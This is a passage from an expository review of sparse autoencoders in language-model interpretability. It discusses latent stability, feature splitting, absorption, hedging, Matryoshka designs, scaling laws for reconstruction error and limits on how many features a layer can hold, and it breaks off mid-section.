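Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and started a new SAE from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable latents. But some directions drifted towards less reproducible ones during that training, which suggests that unstable latents help with reconstruction.

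### What agreement proves

If two runs agree, the seed alone did not produce the result, but the runs may share a bias. Varimax, for example, always returns the same axes for the same data, even if the data have no preferred axes. The L1 penalty could similarly favour the wrong solution among many. Optimal SAEs also avoid nested features, so every run could find "dog" and "other animals" even if the network represents "animal" and "dog". The runs in these studies also share their training text and usually its order, which Lim and colleagues think makes latents easier to match.

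Two SAEs can also have latents with matching directions that activate on different inputs, because a latent's direction does not determine when it is active. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also checking whether removing a latent in one SAE changes the model's output in the same way as removing its match in the other.

Agreement between runs is still useful evidence. In Song and colleagues' artificial data, when runs agreed more with each other, they also agreed more with the true features. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Very few latents were stable, yet their automatic descriptions could still score well, so checking for stability revealed a failure that plausible descriptions would have hidden. For a trained network, stable latents are evidence of real structure in the activation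 vectors, but the network may divide that structure differently than the latents do.

Disagreement doesn't prove that a latent is spurious. If a network has many more features than an SAE has latents, two SAEs could find different features that are all real. But if each SAE drew its features at random from one long list, wider dictionaries would overlap more, because each would cover more of the list. Paulo and Belrose found that wider dictionaries overlap less, so incomplete coverage alone can't explain their results.

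Counting only stable latents might give a more reliable feature count. The table shows the number of stable latents in each TopK SAE, calculated by multiplying the dictionary's width by the stable share that Gerasimov and colleagues report.

| Model and layer | Width 16,384 | Width 32,768 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 7,300 | 14,400 | 28,300 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 8,400 | 18,600 | 20,700 |
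| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 11,200 | 20,600 | 33,400 |

For GPT-2, the number of stable latents nearly doubles each time the width doubles. For Pythia, it grows little at the last increase in width, but almost half of the latents in the widest dictionary are unstable, so the slowdown could reflect a training failure rather than a shortage of features. Fewer latents would count as stable under a matching threshold stricter than 0.7.

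## What happens to the features when the dictionary is made wider?

Widening the dictionary changes the old latents as well as adding new ones. Some old latents split into several, and others stop activating on inputs that they seem to describe. Some of the new latents capture things that the narrower dictionary missed, but others only combine properties that already had latents, so a wider dictionary is not always more complete.

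### Splitting

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same small language model. The narrowest had one latent for base64, a way of writing any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The middle one had three, and the widest had many more. Researchers call this feature splitting.

Of the three latents, one responded mostly to letters in base64 strings and another mostly to digits. The third responded to strings that decoded into ordinary text, a pattern the researchers didn't recognise at first. The split between letters and digits reflects a difference in what the model should predict. Neighbouring digits form a single token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. The digit latent accordingly gave much less support to digits as the next token.

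Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a narrower dictionary summarises each cluster. If so, finding the correct width matters less than it seems. But they also saw that latents at one width could both split and merge to form the latents at the next, so the relationship between widths was more complicated than a tree.

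Features can also split when they have no finer structure. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Aleksandar Makelov and others in which the data come from two round Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions, so there are two true features. Over a wide range of sparsity penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two. In GPT-2, Makelov and others found that a property with only two possible values was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

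### New latents

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish feature splitting from the addition of new features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A set that met all three conditions would give a definite count of features.

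"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Its method, stitching, inserts latents from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent has added information that the narrower SAE lacked, and the paper calls it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower SAE already had the information, which is now counted twice, and the paper calls the latent a reconstruction latent.

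Testing every combination would take too long, so they classify latents by direction. A latent is novel if its cosine similarity to every direction in the narrower SAE is below 0.7. An earlier post, Bussmann and Leask's *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, reports what happened when they added each latent of the 1,536-latent SAE to the 768-latent one, one at a time:

| Class of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
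|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction | 281 | 598 |

By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents, or 43%, are novel. One responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the narrower SAE responds to words like "suggest" and "note", and has a cosine similarity of only 0.35 with it. Adding all 657 reduced the error by almost 10%. Different seeds can't explain most of the novel latents, because Leask and colleagues found a 94% overlap between SAEs of equal width.

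But the boundary between the classes is rough. Almost a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error, and the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.4 for two SAEs trained on the larger model Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues point out that the threshold divides a continuous range of similarities.

Reconstruction latents can still replace their counterparts in the narrower SAE. These swaps nearly always reduced the number of active latents, although most made the reconstruction slightly worse. Leask and colleagues turned the 768-latent SAE into the 1,536-latent one by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, and continued in the same way up to 12,288 latents. A wider SAE covers more information and also represents the old information more sparsely. Only the extra coverage shows that the narrower SAE was incomplete. Stitching can't show that the widest SAE is complete,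 because there is no wider one to compare it with.

### Composition

Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents of the narrower SAE at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle), each along its own direction. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two. If the dictionary is widened to nine latents, it can instead have one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one.

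Both rebuild all nine inputs perfectly, but their sparsity penalties differ. Suppose the six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and every present feature has strength 1. Two separate latents then add 1 each to the penalty. A combined latent points along the sum of two directions, which has length √2, so it adds about 1.41.

| Dictionary | Latents | Active per input | Reconstruction error | Penalty per input |
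|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Combinations | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |

Training therefore favours the nine combinations if the dictionary has room for them, even though the network has only six features. The gap between the two counts grows quickly with the number of attributes. Five attributes with ten values each would need 50 latents if each value had its own, but 100,000 if each combination did.

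The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries don't prevent this, because they assume a fixed limit on how many latents can be active at once. If the limit is one, nine latents are necessary, and if it is two, six are enough. New data could help to choose between the two dictionaries. If the training data had no blue triangles, the dictionary of colours and shapes could still reconstruct one, but the dictionary of combinations would have no latent for it. A rule that also penalised larger dictionaries, as methods based on description length do, could favour the six-latent dictionary too.

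To look for latents in a GPT-2 SAE that combine simpler features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE represents 49,152 directions using 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each direction, and explains 55% of their variance. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

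They then gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It answered correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest direction from that SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

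These results are good evidence that the directions in a wide dictionary share parts, and that narrower dictionaries contain similar parts. They are weaker evidence that the network builds "Einstein" out of "scientist" and "German". The meta-SAE leaves 45% of the variance unexplained, and Shi and colleagues note that the test uses only decoder directions, without activations or interventions. GPT-2 could use "Einstein" as a single variable whose direction is close to that of "scientist" because both make similar words more likely. The meta-latents aren't obviously atomic either, since the researchers also chose the width of the meta-SAE.

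Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. They acknowledge that their methods neither identify canonical units nor tell a researcher which width to use, and they aren't sure that canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they consider connecting latents with human concepts an open problem. They advise trying several widths for each task. When they used single latents to classify text, the effect of width on accuracy varied between data sets.

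### Absorption

A latent can look right on all its strongest examples and still miss many cases. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S". It activated on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

The direction of the "short" latent contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth as large as in the general latent. But the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. When the researchers removed the "short" latent, the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" dropped sharply. When they first deleted the "starts with S" component from it, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was still using the information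 that "short" starts with S, even though the latent that seemed to represent this information did not activate.

The researchers call this absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed part of the general one. It does more harm than ordinary splitting because the general latent no longer activates on some inputs that fit its description. In one case of ordinary splitting, an SAE had separate latents for words starting with uppercase and lowercase L, and a researcher who found both could still detect nearly all such words.

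The arithmetic is the same as for coloured shapes. The feature "starts with S" is present whenever "short" is. If their two directions are perpendicular, with lengths and strengths of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2 for activating both latents but 1.41 for activating a single latent along their sum. The encoder can switch the general latent off by giving it a negative weight for "short", and the reconstruction stays perfect. The general latent then activates only for other words starting with S, like the latent for "other animals" in Dorrell's analysis.

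Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rate at about 35% of the words whose first letter a supervised classifier identified correctly. That rate applies only to spelling and depends on thresholds the researchers set by hand. It is probably too low even for spelling, because the measure counts only cases where the general latent does not activate at all and one specific latent dominates.

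### Hedging

A narrower dictionary reduces absorption but causes a different error. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on data with two perpendicular features. Feature A was present in 25% of inputs, and feature B in a fifth of those and no others. The latent pointed mostly along A but had a component along B about a quarter as large, whereas ideally it would have represented only A.

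A short calculation shows why. It ignores the offsets and the sparsity penalty, and assumes the latent takes whatever strength fits each input best. If the latent points exactly along A, it rebuilds A perfectly but misses B on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.050. If it tilts about 13 degrees towards B, it makes a small error when A appears alone but a smaller error than before when both appear, and the average falls to 0.038, the lowest possible value. At that angle, the component along B is 0.24 times the component along A, close to the ratio measured in the experiment.

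The researchers call this hedging, since the latent partly covers two features instead of fully covering one. Hedging can also happen when the features aren't nested. If they tend to occur together, the latent picks up a positive component of the missing feature, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this. If they tend to exclude each other, the latent picks up a negative component, which a stronger penalty doesn't remove. When the features were correlated but not nested, an SAE with a latent for each feature learned both correctly.

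Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE and continuing to train it, alongside a copy without the additions. An old latent that had been hedging should change direction once a missing feature gets its own latent, so they measured how much the change lay along the new latents' directions, compared with random directions. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest width they tested.

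In one case, a single added latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. Because "rel" is also used for other kinds of links, the broader latent had apparently contained part of the narrower feature.

Whether a merged latent is wrong depends on the network. Shi and colleagues note that networks sometimes merge correlated features, and a dictionary that copied such a merger would describe the network correctly. But if the network keeps the features apart, a researcher faces a trade-off, because widening the dictionary reduces hedging and increases absorption. No width is therefore obviously best for the quality of the latents.

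### Too few or too many factors

Factor analysts can make similar errors. If they keep too few factors, distinct ones merge. For instance, an analyst who keeps one factor for a set of verbal and spatial tests will usually get a blend that describes neither ability well. Keeping too many can produce trivial factors, with high loadings on only one or two tests, or cause rotation to split a real factor into pieces. James Wood, Douglas Tataryn and Richard Gorsuch simulated both errors in 1996 and found that keeping too few factors usually distorted the true ones more than keeping too many. This supports the common advice to keep an extra factor when in doubt.

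The advice doesn't carry over easily to SAEs. A researcher can often recognise a superfluous factor by its weak loadings and ignore it, but an additional latent in an SAE can look meaningful, as "short" does, while making a more general latent less reliable. Factor analysis also doesn't usually penalise high values on two factors for the same person, so it has no direct counterpart to the pressure on an SAE to replace "blue" and "square" with "blue square".

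### Does a hierarchy have a right level?

Some psychologists treat solutions with different numbers of factors as levels of one structure. Lewis Goldberg described a simple way to do this in 2006. The analyst extracts one component, then two, then three and so on, rotates each set, and correlates people's scores at neighbouring levels. The correlations show which broad factor each narrower one comes from. In a related 2005 study, Kristian Markon, Robert Krueger and David Watson found that a disinhibition factor at the three-factor level split at the next level into disagreeableness and low conscientiousness.

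In 1957, John Schmid and John Leiman published a method that puts a general factor and narrower factors into a single solution, in which all the factors are uncorrelated. Suppose verbal, spatial and numerical factors correlate with one another at 0.49, and each test loads 0.8 on one of them. A general factor on which all three load 0.7 would explain these correlations, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The method then gives each test a loading of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 on the general factor and 0.8 × √(1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.57 on its own narrower factor.

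The fit is unchanged. Two verbal tests still correlate at 0.56² + 0.57² ≈ 0.64, and a verbal and a spatial test at 0.56² ≈ 0.31. Three correlated factors and four uncorrelated ones therefore fit the same data equally well. With four factors, each test has two substantial loadings instead of one, which goes against Thurstone's preference for as many zero loadings as possible. An SAE's sparsity penalty similarly discourages having "animal" and "dog" both active.

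Nothing in these methods makes one level correct. A broad factor may be enough to predict someone's average school marks, while a narrower one is more useful for predicting their marks in geometry. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that in a language model the finest level is the real one and the others are summaries. But composition also produces finer latents, and a network with six features for colour and shape doesn't gain three more when someone trains a wider SAE on it.

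Composition also undermines the idea of a single hierarchy. The nine latents for coloured shapes can be grouped into three colours or three shapes, and neither tree is better. Asking which level is right makes sense only after someone has chosen a tree. A level could still be special if the network used it in its computations, but we can't tell that from an SAE's reconstruction error.

### Keeping several levels at once

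If several levels are useful, a dictionary could include all of them. Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and others introduced in 2025 and named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to do this. The first latents in the list must rebuild the activation vector by themselves, then a longer section of the list must do so, and so on up to the full width. Without a separate sparsity penalty, the loss is

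$$\text{loss} = \sum_{m} \beta_m\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\beta_m$ is the weight of that level. In the original design every weight is 1. A general latent near the start of the list can't easily fall silent on "short", because the latent for "short" may come later and isn't available to the shorter sections.

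This reduces absorption, but the shorter sections act as narrow dictionaries, so they hedge. Chanin and colleagues therefore adjusted the weight given to each level. They trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with levels of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 latents, using ten seeds for each setting. Giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next wider one produced better results than equal weights or an ordinary SAE on several benchmarks, including a test of how well a few latents can detect a known concept. It also kept absorption low. Results on one benchmark were better with higher weights for the narrow levels, which the researchers could not fully explain. They also show that a single weight per level can't always cancel both absorption and hedging.

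Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. Their MP-SAE chooses the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. After it subtracts "animal", for instance, the remainder still contains whatever distinguishes a dog from other animals, so the "animal" and "dog" latents can both be active.

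Costa and colleagues tested several designs on 20 artificial concepts arranged in two levels, with 11 parents, three of which had three children each. Two ordinary designs showed absorption. The Matryoshka SAE kept the two levels apart but distorted the relations between children of the same parent. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure as long as siblings were not too similar. On four image models, it also explained more variance than the other designs with the same number of active latents. The researchers present it as a tool for studying hierarchical features rather than a generally better SAE, and warn that it may work poorly if concepts have no hierarchy.

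These designs show that a dictionary can hold both general and specific latents, but they don't determine how many of each a network has. Shi and colleagues observe that Matryoshka training supplies a hierarchy in advance and doesn't establish that the model uses it. The researcher still chooses the size of every level, so a five-level Matryoshka SAE requires five choices of width instead of one.

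## Does the number of features found ever level off?

If a layer has a finite list of features, widening the dictionary should eventually stop turning up new ones. Suppose the layer has exactly 50,000 features and each takes up one latent. Dictionaries of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 latents would find as many features as they had latents. One of 100,000 would find only 50,000, and its other latents would be dead or duplicates. The plateau at 50,000 would measure how many features the layer has, since it would no longer depend on the width the researcher chose.

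The counts of live latents have not leveled off so far. In the *ELROND* study of image models, the live count grew by 41% to 49% each time the width doubled, and the fifth doubling added as large a share as the second. If the count did level off, the cause would need checking, because too little training data or too strong a sparsity penalty could also stop it from rising.

### The error that remains

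Researchers have studied the reconstruction error more closely than the count, because they can measure it without deciding what a feature is. If a dictionary had found everything, the error should stop falling too. In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths on GPT-4 and fitted this formula to the error:

$$L(n,k) = C(k)\,n^{-s(k)} + B(k)$$

Here $n$ is the width, $k$ is the number of active latents per token, and $L$ is the squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average vector. For $k = 32$, the paper's constants give $C \approx 1.49$, $s \approx 0.163$ and $B \approx 0.20$. The table shows the formula's values for $L$, the share of variance left unexplained. Its lower rows are extrapolations.

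| Width | 32 active latents | 128 active latents |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| About 1 million | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| About 1 billion | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| No limit | 0.20 | 0.18 |

The first term is a power law, so it falls smoothly, with no bend to indicate that the features have run out. With 32 active latents, halving this term takes about 70 times as many latents. The constant term means a fifth of the variance would stay unexplained at any width. Gao and colleagues had not expected a constant term, but including one made the formula fit substantially better. They suggest that activation vectors may contain unstructured noise, which is much harder for an SAE to model.

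The constant can't hold at every width, because an infinitely wide autoencoder could reconstruct every vector. At best, the constant describes dictionaries that someone could train in practice.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what the unexplained part consists of. If a dictionary lacks a feature's direction, that feature's contribution stays in the residual, and a linear map should be able to estimate it from the original activation vector. They therefore fitted the best linear map from activation vectors to residuals, and called the part it predicted linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The map predicted about half of the residual, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs.

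For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 active latents, the unexplained share of variance followed $0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$, where $W$ is the width. The nonlinear error stayed at about 0.122 from 16,000 latents to a million. Together, the two fits divide the unexplained variance into three parts:

| Width | Features not yet found | Remaining linear error | Nonlinear error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
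| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.311 |
| About 1 million | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.186 |

If this is right, an even wider dictionary would not find latents for most of what the widest one misses. Engels and colleagues tested the idea by training new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. A better method of choosing the active latents reduced the total error slightly but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The differences between the two SAEs are modest, and in some other layers the nonlinear error did shrink with width. Both kinds of error damaged the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part isn't harmless noise.

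More recent work connects the leftover error to the shape of the data. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Widening the dictionary helped much more in some layers than in others, and the curvature of the region occupied by the activation vectors predicted the difference well. Any fixed set of $k$ latents can only reach points in a flat space of at most $k$ dimensions, and a curved surface bends away from that space.

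In language models, curvature and dimension tend to rise together, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces where they could vary each separately. For most of these surfaces, the number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly the error fell as the SAEs got wider. Curvature mainly determined how much error was left at the largest width. The SAEs rebuilt flat surfaces almost perfectly. In the Gemma models, they could estimate the constant term at only six layers, and they leave open whether it would persist at unlimited width.

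An apparent plateau can also result from too little training. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained SAEs on one layer of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token. The table shows the highest share of variance explained at each width.

| Width | 128 million training tokens | 1.28 billion training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 63.9% | 65.3% |
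| 32,000 | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| 64,000 | 66.5% | 70.3% |
| 128,000 | 67.3% | 72.0% |

With the smaller training budget, the gains nearly stop at 32,000 latents. With ten times as much training, the next two doublings in width still add 2.2 and 1.7 percentage points. Koriagin and colleagues fitted a formula whose ceiling is 76.0% for unlimited width and data. But a different SAE design with 32,000 latents, about 100 of them active, explained 76.3%, so the ceiling depends on the sparsity setting as well as the network.

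### Rare concepts

An SAE can't learn a feature that never occurs in its training data. If a feature occurs on a share $p$ of tokens, and the tokens are independent, the chance that a sample of $U$ tokens contains no instance of it is $(1-p)^U$. For a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens, this chance is 82% with 20 million tokens and 20% with 160 million. Koriagin and colleagues found that the number of different activation vectors an SAE needs grows roughly in proportion to its width, from between 20 and 40 million for 16,000 latents to between 160 and 320 million for 128,000.

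Even with enough data, a dictionary can represent only some concepts. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues examined which concepts had a latent in their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose 100 to 200 single-word names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each name, they had Claude describe the five most active latents, and a person judged whether any description referred specifically to that concept.

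Common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which is a little less than once per million tokens for the narrowest dictionary and a little less than once per 12 million for the widest. The relationship was similar in all four categories. If it holds for larger dictionaries, finding a latent for something mentioned once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

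Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them, but the widest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, so there were clearly more features to find. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern is related to Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ as common as the first. A dictionary ten times as wide would then reach concepts ten times as rare, and the count would level off only once the dictionary covered the rarest concepts the network had learned.

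A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstruction through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" could together identify it. Their result is therefore about when a concept gets its own latent, and a network need not have a separate feature for every concept. They also couldn't tell whether the relevant frequency was a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in the language model's, because the two data sets were very similar.

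### When one feature takes many latents

The number of latents could also keep rising after an SAE has found every feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show how in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, using a model in which training divides $N$ latents among features. They adapted the model from Ari Brill's work on how neural networks improve with size.

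The model assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. Michaud and colleagues accept that real SAEs violate both assumptions. If feature $i$ is present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, and $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on it when it has $n_i$ latents, the SAE has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{with} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Suppose that every feature is either present or absent. A feature without a latent causes a loss of 1 when it is present. With one latent, the SAE reconstructs the feature perfectly and incurs only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$, and further latents bring no benefit. If feature $i$ is present with probability $p_i$, giving it its first latent lowers the total loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, so each new latent should go to the most common feature that doesn't have one. An SAE with $N$ latents therefore finds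 the $N$ most common features, which agrees with what Templeton and colleagues saw. If the number of features were finite, the number found would level off once every feature had a latent.

Suppose that a feature varies continuously, like the hue of a colour, and that its vectors form a circle. If one latent is active at a time, eight evenly spaced latents reconstruct the circle with an average squared error of 5.0% of the squared radius. The error is 1.3% with 16 latents and 0.3% with 32. Adding latents always reduces the error a little, but no finite number eliminates it. Michaud and colleagues use the term "tiling" for covering one feature with many latents in this way. In their own experiment, which used a sparsity penalty, a circle took up dozens of latents before the loss stopped falling.

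The gains from adding latents to tile a feature shrink quickly when the feature is a circle, but they can shrink much more slowly when it has more dimensions. To compare cases, Michaud and colleagues assume that using $n$ latents to represent any feature gives a loss of $n^{-\beta}$ on that feature, where a smaller $\beta$ means slower improvement. They also assume that the $i$th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

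At the best allocation, one more latent must lower the loss by the same amount for every feature, or else moving a latent would help. For feature $i$, that amount is $\beta p_i n_i^{-(1+\beta)}$. Setting it equal for all features gives

$$n_i = \kappa\, i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

where $\kappa$ depends on how many latents there are in total. The SAE has found a feature if this formula gives it at least about one latent. The rarest feature found, number $D$, therefore satisfies $\kappa D^{-\gamma} \approx 1$, so $D \approx \kappa^{1/\gamma}$.

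If $\beta$ is below $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is above 1, and the sum of $i^{-\gamma}$ stays finite however many features it includes. The total number of latents, $N$, is then proportional to $\kappa$, which gives

$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

If $\beta$ is above $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$.

For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 1.1/1.5, or about 0.73. Ten times as many latents then find about 5.4 times as many features, and a thousand times as many find about 158 times. The most common feature takes about 30% of the latents. The number of features found never levels off in this example, because the model has an endless list of them. But the number of latents exceeds the number of features found by a growing factor.

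A single continuous feature can take up most of an SAE's latents. Michaud and colleagues ran a simulation in which only the most common feature could be tiled and all the others were either present or absent. When $\beta$ was far below $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents went to the continuous one.

Michaud and colleagues doubt that real SAEs behave like this, mainly because real features also vary in intensity, but they don't settle the question. When they trained SAEs on hollow spheres, where every point is equally far from the centre, some spheres could take up at least 10,000 latents, and $\beta$ was about 0.05 for those with six to eight dimensions. When the distance from the centre also varied, the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, one pointing each way. Tiling should also produce many latents with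 almost identical directions, but they found few in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

Nobody knows $\alpha$ for a language model. Michaud and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7, because latent frequencies in two SAEs fell with rank as power laws with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74. But in their formula this exponent is $-(1+\alpha)$, so the measurements would make $\alpha$ negative and rule out the harmful case. They also warn that tiling and absorption could make latent frequencies a poor estimate of feature frequencies.

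Evidence from Llama-3.1-8B suggests that some tiling occurs. Bhalla and colleagues reconstructed concepts such as days and colours from SAE latents, adding the most useful remaining latent at each step. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept occupied. Their result is an average over several SAE designs, so it doesn't show how the number of latents per concept grows with width, and $\beta$ depends on that growth.

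### Measuring a coastline

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) compares counting features to measuring a coastline. A shorter ruler follows more of the small bays and gives a longer measurement, possibly without limit. Wider dictionaries might similarly give ever more features.

To test this, they used an effective count that gives little weight to rarely used latents. They calculate each latent's share $p_i$ of the total activity over many inputs, and then

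$$F = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The negated sum is the entropy of the shares. Four equally active latents give an effective count of 4, but if one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, the count is about 2.6. Splitting a latent into equal halves multiplies the count by $2^s$, where $s$ is the latent's share of the activity. Splitting a latent with a quarter of the activity therefore raises the count by 19%, while splitting one with a hundredth raises it by only 0.7%.

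Bereska and colleagues applied this to a network with 64 neurons that had learned three tasks, each of which was to decide whether four binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. They trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents with different sparsity penalties. With penalties of 0.1 and above, the effective count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising over the whole range, which they attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

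This is the clearest plateau in any of these studies, but it depends on the penalty. Bereska and colleagues have some independent support for using a penalty of 0.1. In toy models with 20 known features and five neurons, effective counts at that penalty correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the models' weights. The method therefore ranks these networks well, but its counts could still all be too high or too low. A stronger penalty also doesn't prevent every kind of surplus latent, because it encourages an SAE to combine "blue" and "square" into "blue square".

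A plateau in the effective count wouldn't prove that the number of features is finite, either. If infinitely many features had frequencies proportional to $i^{-1.5}$ (so $\alpha$ is 0.5) and were all equally strong when present, their effective count would be only about 25, because the rare features contribute so little. In one layer of Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active at least once, but the effective count was 5,600.

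Bereska and colleagues say that the absolute number changes with the SAE's settings, and they recommend using it only to compare networks analysed in the same way. They followed a small network as it learned to add numbers that wrap around at 53, like hours on a clock. Its effective count dropped sharply when it began to solve sums it had not been trained on.

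## Does the size of a network limit how many features it can hold?

Wider dictionaries keep yielding more latents, so training them has not revealed an upper limit on the number of features. The network itself might impose one, because each layer has a fixed number of dimensions. Researchers have calculated several such limits, which range from about 7,000 to about $10^{199}$ features for a layer with 4,096 dimensions, depending on what counts as holding a feature.

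### Nearly perpendicular directions

With superposition, the number of directions that fit in $n$ dimensions depends on how much they may overlap. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them.

Random directions already overlap very little, as Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show with a standard argument. Build each direction from $n$ numbers, each of them $+1/\sqrt{n}$ or $-1/\sqrt{n}$ at random. The overlap of two such directions is then an average of $n$ random signs, and the probability that its size exceeds $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-n\mu^2/2}$. Among $m$ directions there are fewer than $m^2/2$ pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds $\mu$ is less than $m^2e^{-n\mu^2/2}$. If that is at most 1, some set of $m$ directions has no such pair. Sets of this kind therefore exist for every $m$ up to

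$$m = e^{n\mu^2/4}$$

This number grows exponentially with $n$, and it also depends heavily on $\mu$. The table is for 4,096 dimensions.

| Largest overlap allowed | Smallest angle | Number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 4,096 |
| 0.01 | 89.4° | at most 6,900 |
| 0.1 | 84.3° | at least 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 78.5° | at least 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.3 | 72.5° | at least 10⁴⁰ |

The second row comes from the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues review. Among $m$ directions, some pair must overlap by at least $\sqrt{(m-n)/(n(m-1))}$. For large $m$ this approaches $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1/64 here, so a tolerance below 1/64 allows few extra directions. The last three rows give numbers of directions that are guaranteed to fit, and better arrangements might fit more.

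### Reading two features from one number

A network can use stored directions only if later layers can recover the features' strengths, which depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which a layer represents two features with a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is independently either absent (0) or present (1).

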